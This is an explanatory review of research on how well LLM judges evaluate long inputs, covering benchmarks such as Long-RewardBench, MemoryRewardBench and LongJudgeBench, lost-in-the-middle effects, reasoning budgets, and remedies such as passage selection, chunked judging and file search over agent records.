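Most tests of LLM judges use short responses. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 195 tokens per response in RewardBench and 446 in JudgeBench. Results from these tests may not apply to a judge that checks an answer against a whole contract or compares two research reports. Judges often become less accurate on longer inputs, but the size of the drop depends on the judge, the task and which part of the input is long.

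### What makes an input long

A judge's input can be long because it includes a long source document that the response must agree with, a long response, or long instructions, which may include a rubric, a list of requirements or solved examples.

When the source document is long, the judge has to find the few passages relevant to a short response. When the response is long, the judge has to assess whether its parts fit together and whether it answers the question. When the instructions are long, the judge has to apply many criteria at once.

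Which remedies help also depends on what makes the input long. Suppose a judge compares two 1,000-token answers about a 60,000-token document. Scoring each answer separately would shorten the input only from 62,000 tokens to 61,000. If the judge is instead comparing two 60,000-token reports with no source document, scoring them separately would halve the input.

### Why fitting in the context window is not enough

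When an input exceeds the context window, the provider may reject it or software may cut part of it. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges were less accurate on truncated prompts than on prompts that fit, especially when the judge had a small window. The longer examples may also have been harder, so the missing text may not explain the whole gap.

A judge may overlook important parts of an input even when all of it fits in the context window. A model uses a mechanism called attention to weight earlier tokens when it generates each new one, and a crucial passage may get too little weight. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared these weights with an estimate of how much each token influenced the output. On a synthetic task, the model gave too little attention to influential tokens and too much to irrelevant ones.

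Models are particularly likely to miss evidence in the middle of the input, an effect called "lost in the middle". *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin et al., 2026) measured it with BABILong, which hides simple facts in long unrelated text. The study divided each input into five equal parts and grouped the questions by which part contained the supporting sentence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev were all least accurate when the sentence was near the middle. Jev, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, was 80.4% accurate there.

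The inputs were only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens long, and the models were answering questions rather than judging responses. If the effect carries over to judging, a judge comparing two long reports would be most likely to miss details near the end of the first and the start of the second.

The more claims a judge has to check, the more likely it is to miss evidence for at least one. If a response makes ten claims and the judge has a 97% chance of finding the support for each, it finds support for all ten only 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). When it misses a supporting passage, it may treat a true claim as invented. Omissions are even harder to judge, as Fox and colleagues found with clinical notes.

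### When length hurts even though the model can find the evidence

A model can find the evidence and still use it poorly. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems and inserted up to 30,000 irrelevant tokens between the information and the question. The problems covered school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions, coding, and a simple task that gave the values of 50 variables and asked for the sum of three.

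When the knowledge questions were extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2% compared with the short versions. Yet when asked in separate runs to recite the information and the question at that length, the model did so exactly in 970 of 1,000 cases.

The irrelevant essay text might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced it with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell, even when they put the spaces before the information so that the information came right before the question.

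They then blocked two open models from attending to the inserted tokens. Each model could attend only to the information and the question, as in the short version, but these were still thousands of positions apart. The table shows Llama's accuracy in percent by the size of this gap.

| Task | No gap | 7,500 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three variables | 97.0 | 62.0 | 47.0 |
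| School mathematics | 86.1 | 82.8 | 66.5 |
| Knowledge questions | 62.8 | 46.9 | 41.7 |
| Coding | 57.3 | 35.3 | 7.3 |

This result is the strongest evidence that length itself can reduce accuracy, because the model had nothing to search through or be distracted by. Du and colleagues link the result to training, which can leave a model worse at handling some positions in the input than others.

Larger commercial models lost less accuracy when the inserted text was blank space. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the three variables perfectly with 30,000 spaces inserted, and Gemini improved on school mathematics. Claude's accuracy on the knowledge questions, however, fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so some of its answers were probably unreadable or missing. Claude's published figures are also identical on two unrelated tasks, which suggests a copying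 error.

As a remedy, Du and colleagues have the model recite the relevant information, then solve the problem in a new prompt that contains only the recitation and the question. On mathematics problems extended to 26,250 tokens, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy by 5.6 points on problems with no added text, so not all of the gain came from shortening the input. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a standard long-document test, but at most 2.2 points at 128K tokens.

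This study did not test judging, and all five of its models are now old. A judge could use the same remedy by first extracting the passages that bear on each claim, but its verdict would then ignore any relevant passage it failed to extract.

### Judging answers about long documents

Tang and colleagues built Long-RewardBench to test judges on inputs of up to 128K tokens. It contains 1,000 pairs of responses and 900 sets of two to four responses to rank. The tasks are answering questions about documents, summarizing, learning from examples in the prompt, handling unsafe requests, citing sources, coding and mathematics. To produce worse responses, the researchers removed relevant passages from the document, cut it short or added distracting text, and then had a model answer.

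A preliminary experiment tested four open judges with 8 or 70 billion parameters on two tasks, using 150 pairs per length range. Most did well on inputs under 1K tokens, and one was nearly 100% accurate at judging answers about a single document. At 4K tokens, all four fell below 50%, the score expected from guessing, and none consistently exceeded 50% on longer inputs. At 128K, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on one task.

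Stronger judges also did poorly on the full benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 40.9% and Qwen2.5-72B averaged 42.7%, compared with 37.5% for random choice. That baseline is below 50% because guessing the exact order of three or four responses is hard:

(1,000 × 50% + 300 × 50% + 300 × 16.7% + 300 × 4.2%) / 1,900 = 37.5%

An appendix defines the ranking score differently, as the share of responses placed in the right position. By that definition, guessing would average 43.4%, and both models' scores would be below chance.

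Accuracy varied with input length, which the overall average doesn't show. The table shows accuracy on the pairs only, where guessing gives 50%. The last row is for a judge that Tang and colleagues trained for long inputs.

| Judge | Average | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.1 | 57.9 | 49.0 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 64.7 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.5 | 61.4 | 57.1 | 59.6 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 80.8 |
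| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.0 | 74.9 | 59.7 | 44.5 | 32.8 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.4 | 53.9 | 48.2 | 34.9 | 23.4 | 44.8 | 25.2 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 9.6 | 44.0 | 13.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B after long-input training | 62.1 | 60.3 | 51.8 | 55.5 | 53.3 | 64.7 | 87.0 |

The collapse in accuracy beyond 4K tokens in the preliminary experiment was therefore not universal. Gemini and Qwen2.5-72B were most accurate at 128K, where they scored about 20 points higher than at 4K, a difference too large to be noise. But longer inputs probably did not make judging easier. The mix of tasks also changes with length, and questions about a single document make up 45% of the benchmark's items at 128K but only 4% at 4K. The table can't separate the effect of length from that of the task mix.

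### How a judge can score below chance

Guessing between two responses would score about 50%, so it can't alone explain a score of 25% or 0%. Tang and colleagues found that judges often ignored the required output format on long inputs, which lowers measured accuracy if unreadable verdicts count as errors. Llama-3.3-70B's 36.5% at 128K could mean that it gave a readable verdict 73% of the time and guessed on those (0.73 × 0.5 = 0.365). It could also mean that every verdict was readable and the judge chose the worse response 63.5% of the time. Enforcing the output format could fix the first problem but not the second. Gemma-2-27B's zeros are more simply explained by its 8K context window.

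Some judges also wrote explanations that contradicted their verdicts, for example by favoring one response and then choosing the other. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges could evaluate the responses but failed to give verdicts consistent with their evaluations. Their examples do not show how often this happened.

### What the automatic labels can miss

Some of the judges' apparent errors may be errors in the labels. Tang and colleagues decided which response was better by comparing each one with a reference answer, using an automatic metric chosen for the task. For summaries they used ROUGE-L, which rewards a response for containing the same words as the reference in the same order. One common version is

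ROUGE-L = 2 × shared words in order / (words in response + words in reference)

Suppose the reference is "The company did not raise prices in 2024". The false statement "The company did raise prices in 2024" shares seven words with it and scores 14/15, or 0.93. The accurate paraphrase "Prices stayed the same that year" shares only two words with it and scores 4/14, or 0.29. A judge that correctly chose the paraphrase would be marked wrong.

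The researchers reduced this risk by pairing responses whose scores differed clearly, typically by 40% to 80%. Wrong labels are therefore unlikely to explain judges' scores near zero, but they make small differences between judges hard to interpret.

The judges in this study are also much weaker than frontier models. In a small rerun of the benchmark in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), GPT-5.6's accuracy stayed at about 81% as inputs grew from 4K to 64K tokens.

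### Training small judges for long inputs

Tang and colleagues also trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to judge long inputs. Reliable training examples were hard to get because even strong models made mistakes on long documents. The researchers picked out the relevant passages, had a strong model judge the responses using only those passages, and then added the rest of the document back. The small models learned to give the same verdicts from the full text.

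The next stage trained the judge to give explanations that matched its verdicts. Several strong models scored each response separately and explained their scores. The judgment that agreed best with the others became the preferred example, and judgments that agreed poorly became the rejected ones. The training then minimized

loss = −log σ(β(ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻) − γ)

Here ℓ⁺ is the log-probability per token that the small judge assigns to the preferred judgment, and ℓ⁻ is the average for the rejected ones. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred judgment becomes more likely than the rejected ones. The constants β and γ, set to 0.5 and 2.5, control how strongly training pushes ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ apart.

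Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on the pairs rose from 38.4% to 53.6% after the first stage of training and to 62.1% after the second. Its overall score, which also covers the rankings, was 43.9%, higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Each model took at most 36 hours to train on eight GPUs.

The models probably improved partly because the first stage of training explicitly taught them to produce readable verdicts. The training data also resembled the test data, because the researchers created responses for both using altered or distracting context. On RewardBench, which has short inputs, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 78.1% after training, although two of the other trained models kept or improved their scores. Simpler ways of extending a judge's context window caused larger drops in accuracy on short inputs.

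### Judging long records of a model's work

The same group tested newer judges on a different kind of long input. Some models process a long text in chunks and update their notes, called memory, after each chunk. In *MemoryRewardBench*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave judges the original material, two records of such updates and the result of each, and had them choose the better record. The 2,400 items cover reasoning over long texts, long conversations and long-form writing.

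The table shows accuracy in percent, with unreadable verdicts counted as wrong. The task mix varied with length here too, but the paper gives enough detail to estimate its effect. The second row shows what Claude Opus 4.5 would have scored if its accuracy in each of the ten test settings had not changed with length.

| Judge | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.9 | 79.7 | 78.3 | 73.4 | 68.8 |
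| Claude Opus 4.5, expected from task mix | 70.4 | 77.8 | 76.0 | 74.9 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 69.0 | 75.4 | 75.3 | 63.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 67.8 | 63.6 | 76.7 | 66.8 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 | 44.6 | 35.8 |

The task mix explains almost all of Claude's improvement from 8K to 16K, but only about a third of its decline from 16K to 128K. At 128K, Claude was about 5 points less accurate than expected from the task mix alone, a gap of roughly two standard errors. Length therefore seems to have reduced its accuracy, but by much less than it reduced Llama's. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro are about a year old, so current frontier judges may do better.

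Verdicts also depended more on the order of the two records when the inputs were longer. Most of the open judges that Tang and colleagues tested for position consistency scored below 50% beyond 32K tokens. Only GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen2.5-72B stayed above 50% at most lengths. The published consistency results do not include Claude or Gemini.

Judges were inconsistent mostly when both records led to the correct result and they had to decide which one had better notes. In those cases, they tended to favor the record that came first. They were much more consistent when only one record led to the correct result. A clear difference in the final result seems to protect a judge from order effects even when the input is long.

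Tagging each memory update in a conversation with its topic also made long records easier to judge, raising GLM-4.5-Air's accuracy from 62.0% to 75.9%. Like reciting the evidence first, the tags reduce how much text the judge has to search.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Aligning Agents via Planning* that all three kinds of judge they tested were much less accurate on long records of agents using tools. The judges compared two complete attempts at a task, including every tool call and its output. A panel of LLMs produced the preference labels, and humans checked a sample, so some labels on the longest attempts may be wrong for the same reasons that the judges' answers were.

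### Judging long reports and stories

Chen and colleagues studied long responses in LongJudgeBench, published in June 2026. Its 1,966 outputs average about 9,250 tokens and include research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, chains of reasoning and medical reviews. Human experts provided the reference judgments, which avoids the problem with automatic labels.

To isolate the effect of length, Chen and colleagues split each of the six datasets into four equal groups by length and tested four strong judges without rubrics or references.

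| Dataset | What happened as outputs got longer |
|---|---|
| New set of research reports | Accuracy generally fell |
| Scientific surveys | Accuracy generally fell |
| Chains of reasoning | Accuracy generally fell |
| Older set of research reports | Accuracy peaked in the second-shortest group |
| Creative writing | No decline, and some judges improved |
| Medical reviews | No clear pattern |

Even where accuracy fell, length may not be the only cause. For example, models often write longer chains of reasoning for harder problems, so the judge may have struggled with the problem's difficulty. Separating the two effects would require versions of the same response that differ only in length.

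A harder task can lower accuracy more than a longer input does. For each topic, the judges ranked four scientific surveys averaging 28,758 tokens each, so the surveys alone came to about 115,000 tokens. The four strong judges ordered 65% to 78% of survey pairs correctly. They got only 46% to 54% right when comparing the insight of two medical reviews, even though the two reviews together averaged under 10,000 tokens. Within the survey dataset, however, longer surveys were harder to judge.

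A long response can also look more thorough than it is. One user asked how to simulate an electric field when a molecule's orientation is uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long, mostly general background, with only a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. The judge rewarded coverage of related topics without checking whether the response had addressed the user's problem.

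### Long instructions, rubrics and examples

The evidence on longer judging instructions is weaker, because none of these studies varied the length of the instructions while keeping their content the same. MemoryRewardBench (Tang et al.) varied how many of a writing task's requirements the judge could see. Accuracy peaked when the judge saw about a quarter of them, then leveled off or fell. Seeing more requirements should have made violations easier to find, so the judges apparently did not make full use of the longer list.

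Adding useful material can improve accuracy even though it lengthens the input. Seven solved examples made Jayarao and colleagues' small judge more accurate on short responses. In LongJudgeBench, adding reference material raised average accuracy from 53.3% to 58.7%, while accuracy with both reference material and a rubric was 57.9%. Some of the combined prompts exceeded the judge's context window, and Chen and colleagues counted these as errors, so the small decline does not show that rubrics and references interfere with each other.

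### Why the results differ

Accuracy fell most for older or smaller models, and some of those drops reflect unreadable verdicts or context windows that were too small. Newer judges lost much less accuracy at comparable lengths. The claim that judges fail beyond 4K tokens holds for the four models in the preliminary experiment, but it is out of date as a general claim.

Among capable judges, length appears to affect accuracy most when the verdict depends on details spread through the input, such as whether a model kept its notes up to date over a long conversation. It matters less when one response is clearly wrong or when the judge can check against a reference answer. In LongJudgeBench, reference answers raised accuracy in judging chains of reasoning from 55% to 82%, a far larger gain than the average across all tasks. Accuracy did not decline with length for creative writing, perhaps because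 the judge can form a preference from the style without checking every detail.

Some of the remaining disagreement arises because the mix of tasks changes with length. Long-RewardBench and MemoryRewardBench both use different items at different lengths, so a rise or fall in accuracy may reflect easier or harder questions. Du and colleagues avoided this by lengthening the same problems, but they did not test LLMs as judges. A better test would embed the same pair of responses and the same evidence in documents of increasing length.

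### The longest inputs tested

Long-RewardBench and MemoryRewardBench report judging accuracy by input length up to 128K tokens, the longest of any study covered here. The sets of four surveys in LongJudgeBench averaged about 115K tokens, so some may have exceeded 128K, but the published scores combine them with shorter sets.

Evidence beyond 128K comes from tasks other than judging:

- *ATLAS* (2026) tested models on inputs from 8K to 1 million tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score for lengths up to 128K, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best for lengths up to 1 million. Being good at finding information did not guarantee being good at using it.
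- In *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests agents, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 96.0% at 8K tokens to 34.0% at 128K and 14.7% at 256K. The longest setting exceeded the model's 200K context window, which may explain part of the final drop.
- *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) used inputs of 128K to 365K tokens. Several frontier models did well on the easier versions, but accuracy dropped sharply for all of them as the tasks became more difficult.

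Claude Opus 4.5 was 68.8% accurate at 128K tokens in MemoryRewardBench, about twice its score at that length in LOCA-bench. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because a judge choosing between two records in MemoryRewardBench would get 50% by guessing. Still, a model's score on one long-input task is a poor guide to how well it will judge, even at the same length.

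## Whether extra reasoning compensates for long inputs

In the most direct test so far, turning reasoning on raised a strong judge's accuracy on long documents by only about one point. Reasoning may have helped another judge more on long records of AI agents' work. Long inputs also leave less room in the context window for the judge's reasoning, which is rarely a problem with short inputs.

### How the input and the thinking share one window

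Suppose a judge with a 128,000-token context window has to check a 120,000-token record of an agent's work. That leaves

128,000 − 120,000 = 8,000

tokens for thinking and the verdict, and the judging instructions use up some of those. A judge that thought as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro did when grading proofs (about 2,400 tokens by default and 10,400 at high effort) would usually finish at the default setting but often run out of room at high effort, whatever its output cap.

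Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, modeled this trade-off for groups of language models that solve a problem, read each other's answers and vote. The number of tokens a model has left for thinking is

g = W − H − c

where W is the window, H is everything the model has to read, and c is a small fixed overhead. Its accuracy then depends on g:

accuracy = p × φ(g), where φ(g) = gᵏ / (gᵏ + g₀ᵏ)

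Here p is the model's accuracy with unlimited thinking tokens. The thinking gain, φ, is the fraction of p that the model reaches with g tokens. The model reaches half of p at g₀ tokens, and a larger k makes the rise steeper.

To fit the curve, Nguyen and colleagues capped a single model's output at lengths from 64 to 4,096 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school mathematics, they found p = 87.4%, g₀ = 256 and k = 6.9. On competition mathematics, the values were 67.6%, 433 and 3.7. These curves give the following accuracies, in percent:

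| Tokens left for thinking | Grade-school mathematics | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 256 | 43.7 | 8.5 |
| 512 | 86.7 | 44.0 |
| 1,024 | 87.4 | 64.9 |
| 2,048 | 87.4 | 67.4 |

Under this model, extra reading barely affects accuracy until it leaves so little room for thinking that accuracy drops sharply. The group experiments fit that prediction. With a 1,200-token window, groups that voted without reading each other's answers were 42 points more accurate than groups that read them. Excluding the settings with almost no room to think, the gap was 14 points. With a 6,000-token window, it was under 1 point.

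Giving an LLM judge a document improves its accuracy only if the document helps more than the lost room for reasoning hurts. Suppose a judge with enough room to reason would be 60% accurate without the document and 80% accurate with it. If the document takes up so much room that the judge keeps only 70% of that higher accuracy, it will be 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% accurate, which is lower than the 60% it would reach without the document.

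The models in this study had 3 to 12 billion parameters, most of the windows held 1,200 to 6,500 tokens, and none of the tasks involved judging. A reasoning judge often needs thousands of tokens, so the fitted values do not apply to such a judge, though the shape of the curve might.

### Models may think less when the input is long

A judge with a million-token window would have plenty of room to reason after reading a 120,000-token record, but it might not use that room. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five reasoning models the same problems with and without a long passage from Shakespeare's plays before each problem. On 400 olympiad mathematics problems, all five used fewer reasoning tokens and were less accurate when the passage was included. The average reasoning length of gpt-oss-120b fell from 24,180 tokens to 11,876, and its accuracy fell from 73.8%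 to 64.0%. Gemini 3 Flash changed least, with its average reasoning length falling from 23,090 tokens to 19,879 and its accuracy from 82.8% to 80.3%.

The models mostly cut back on checking their answers. In Qwen3-32B's reasoning on another set of problems, the part before the first candidate answer shrank by 12%, while the part after it shrank by 36%. To test whether the input caused this, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write that stretch again. The model ended its reasoning there 21% of the time with no added text, 26% with 128 added tokens and 46% with 16,000. The preceding reasoning was identical in each case, so the added text must have made the model stop sooner.

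A higher effort setting might restore some of those checks, but the study did not vary effort. When it forced models to recheck their work, how well this worked also depended on whether the irrelevant text was present. These models were solving problems and quickly dismissed the Shakespeare as irrelevant, but a judge's record contains evidence it needs, so a longer record could also give it more to reason about.

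### The same judge with and without reasoning

The most direct evidence on judges is the November 2026 rerun of Long-RewardBench in *To Jev or Not to Jev*. It used 243 pairs of responses about documents of 4K to 64K tokens. GPT-5.6 judged each pair twice, and was 81.3% accurate with reasoning off and 82.7% accurate at medium effort.

The table shows accuracy in percent on 216 of the pairs. The other 27 were too long for Kev-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that, like Jev, returns only probabilities.

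| Judge | 4K (59 pairs) | 8K (59) | 16K (48) | 32K (41) | 64K (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 83.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.5 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 84.7 | 84.7 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 79.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 66.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, no reasoning | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 | 55.6 |
| Kev-4B | 78.0 | 59.3 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 44.4 |

GPT-5.6's accuracy showed no steady decline as the documents grew. The apparent drop with reasoning in the 64K column, from 88.9% to 77.8%, is a difference of one verdict, because that column has only 9 pairs. Across all 216 pairs, reasoning produced a net gain of two correct verdicts.

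Reasoning helped the same judge much more on short responses, raising its accuracy on JudgeBench from 84.4% to 93.1%. The long documents may have made the extra reasoning less effective, but the test sets also differ in other ways. JudgeBench has many problems that a judge can solve by reasoning, while some of Long-RewardBench's automatic labels may be wrong, and better reasoning wouldn't help a judge match those. Wrong labels may also be why Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower with reasoning than GPT-5.6 did without it.

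A lack of reasoning does not by itself explain why Kev-4B lost about 19 points between 4K and 8K. Kev-4B cannot reason, but Haiku 5.5 also ran without reasoning and showed no drop between those lengths. A reasoning model of the same size would make a better comparison. Qwen3.5-4B improved from 65.6% to 84.0% on JudgeBench with reasoning enabled, but the study did not test it on long documents.

### Judging records of agents' work

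Agent records are a harder test, because a judge often has to compare an action with something that happened many steps earlier. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had judges mark each step of an agent's work as correct, neutral or wrong, using 1,000 records with 8,509 steps, all labeled by people. On the longest quarter of the records, judges' accuracy at finding the first wrong step fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points. Gemini's accuracy fell a lot without thinking but stayed relatively stable with it.

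This is the best evidence that reasoning can compensate for length, but the longer records also came from different tasks. Conversations with customers typically took 13 to 16 steps, while questions answered from Wikipedia took 3 to 5, so thinking may have helped with the harder tasks rather than with the length. The records were also fairly short, averaging 8.5 steps.

In another comparison, *To Jev or Not to Jev* found that reasoning gave GPT-5.6 little benefit in estimating whether web agents had succeeded. The test used 292 records, with the longest text cut short. Given one successful run and one failed run, GPT-5.6 rated the successful one higher 90.7% of the time without reasoning and 91.8% with it.

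Finding where an agent went wrong is harder than deciding whether it failed. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested how often models could find the faulty step in 311 records of an agent playing a text game. Each record has 30 steps and one error, which the benchmark's developers introduced by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step. GPT-4.1 identified the faulty step in 58.8% of the records and Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2%, compared with about 3% for guessing. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model running at medium effort, identified it in 56.3%, so it had no advantage over GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering.

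When Xu and Gao removed the agent's reasoning from the records, the judges' accuracy fell by 42 to 46 points, to between 11% and 15%. Much of the evidence was in that reasoning. In one record, the agent says in its reasoning that a book is ready to put down before it has found the book. A judge that sees only the actions may have no error to find. This matters in practice because many commercial models hide their reasoning, so judges never receive it.

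The benchmark does not show whether judges compare steps. A word-counting program that processed each step separately picked the faulty one in all 311 records, because the introduced errors had recognizable wording. Small judges trained on the benchmark's labels also scored almost 100%, but they did so by detecting where the agent's reasoning stopped. Adding reasoning after the error lowered their accuracy by 31 to 99 points.

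### Letting the judge search the record

Some records are too long to put in a prompt. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) stored them as files and gave judges tools to search and read them. The judges had to find the original cause of a failure, which may come long before the visible error.

After the judge's first answer, the researchers either repeatedly asked it to reconsider or used Continual Search, in which they asked it to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not yet read. The table shows Claude Opus 4.8's scores after four turns. Scores are comparable only within a row because each test set is scored differently.

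| Test set | Median record length | First answer | After reconsidering | After searching further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix | 286K tokens | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 |
| TRAIL | 100K | 0.482 | 0.488 | 0.543 |
| TELBench | 39K | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.152 |
| AgentRx | 7.2K | 0.414 | 0.379 | 0.379 |
| Who&When | 2.4K | 0.373 | 0.349 | 0.349 |

Searching further helped on long records but not on short ones, where the judge had already read nearly everything and the extra turns mainly led it to change its answer. The long-record results are less certain than they look. TELBench has only 33 records, and its gain is two more correct answers. On the 50 records of MegaRCA-Mix, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.356 to 0.569 whether it was told to search further or just to reconsider.

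Opus 4.8 seems to have improved because it read more. On MegaRCA-Mix, it had looked at 70.5% of the key files by its first answer. That rose to 98.5% with Continual Search but only to 75.6% when it reconsidered its answer. In one case, it first blamed an agent for giving up too early, then opened a log it had skipped and found that the agent had waited the full time for a reply that never came.

Raising the effort level made no consistent difference. On TRAIL with Continual Search, Opus 4.8 scored 0.543 at maximum effort and about 0.505 at both low and high effort. But four runs of the standard setup, which used maximum effort, ranged from 0.505 to 0.543, so noise could explain the whole gap. Claude Sonnet 5 scored lowest at low effort and slightly lower at maximum than at high. Searching helped more consistently, beating reconsidering in all four Opus runs by an average of 0.047.

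Running the judge four times and taking a majority vote lowered Opus 4.8's score on TRAIL to 0.430. It also cost $6.52 per record, compared with $3.43 for Continual Search.

Every judge in the study used files, so the study does not show that searching files is better than reading the whole record in one prompt. Even with file search, scores fell as the records grew on all three long test sets. In the longest third of MegaRCA-Mix and TELBench, Continual Search did no better than the first answer.

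### What each remedy can lose

Each way of shortening what the judge reads at one time can leave out something it needs.

| Remedy | What the judge reads | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting relevant passages | Only the selected text | Evidence that the selection step skipped |
| Judging in pieces | One part of the record per request | Contradictions between parts |
| Search tools | Only what it chooses to open | Evidence it never thought to look for |

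Selection works best when the relevant material is clear in advance, as when a response quotes a figure that the judge can look up in the source. It works less well for omissions, because the response contains nothing for the judge to look up.

Judging in pieces can fail even when the judge reads every word. For example, a judge might check a 30-step record in three parts of ten steps. At step 7, the agent looks on a shelf and correctly notes that the book is not there. At step 24, it says it has the book and is ready to put it down, which is reasonable if it picked up the book earlier. The judge misses the contradiction and passes both parts because no single request contains both steps.

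With this split, 300 of the 435 pairs of steps, or 69%, fall in different parts. Overlapping the parts slightly would catch only contradictions between nearby steps. To cover every pair, the judge would have to read each part together with every other part. For a 120,000-token record in ten parts, that takes 45 requests of 24,000 tokens, or 1.08 million tokens, nine times the length of the record. Passing a summary from each part to the next uses fewer tokens, but the summary may leave out the fact that the book was missing because it did not seem important at step 7.

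Xu and Gao's results on another benchmark, AFTraj, fit this concern. A word-based program that read one turn at a time found 65.7% of the errors that researchers had introduced but only 20.0% of those that agents had made on their own. GPT-4.1, which could see all the earlier turns, found 48.1% of the introduced errors and 54.5% of the agents' own. The two kinds of error came largely from different tasks, which may account for much of the contrast.

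Scoring each record separately, instead of comparing two at once, halves the input to each call and keeps each record whole. Wang and colleagues found that pairwise judges lost accuracy fastest on agent records beyond 32K tokens, while models that scored one record at a time declined more gradually. The single-record scorers were a different kind of model from the pairwise judges, so the format may not be the only reason for the slower decline.

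A developer can also split the questions instead of the record, asking about one criterion per request and including the whole record each time. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) found that models spend fewer thinking tokens on each task when several share a request, and that tasks needing long reasoning suffer most. Separate requests avoid this and keep distant passages together, but the judge must reread the full record for every criterion. Two-stage judging of clinical notes benefited from a similar split, in which the judge gave a separate verdict on each fact.

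More requests do not always help. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) needed judges to track dozens of goals across hundreds of steps of computer use and, after trying many designs, put the whole record in one request. *DeFA* (2026), which traces a failure through the dependencies between steps, made about nine requests per record and was more accurate than the alternatives at every length. Even so, it found the exact faulty step in only 17.2% of Who&When records with 33 to 130 steps, compared with 45.8% of those with 11 to 32 steps.

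Search tools keep the whole record available, so a judge can trace a claim at step 24 back to step 7. But it may stop searching once it has a plausible answer. On TRAIL, Opus 4.8 had read only about 24,000 different tokens after four turns, although half the records were longer than 100,000 tokens. A developer can see from the log which files the judge never opened, but has no such log to check when a judge overlooks a passage in a long prompt.
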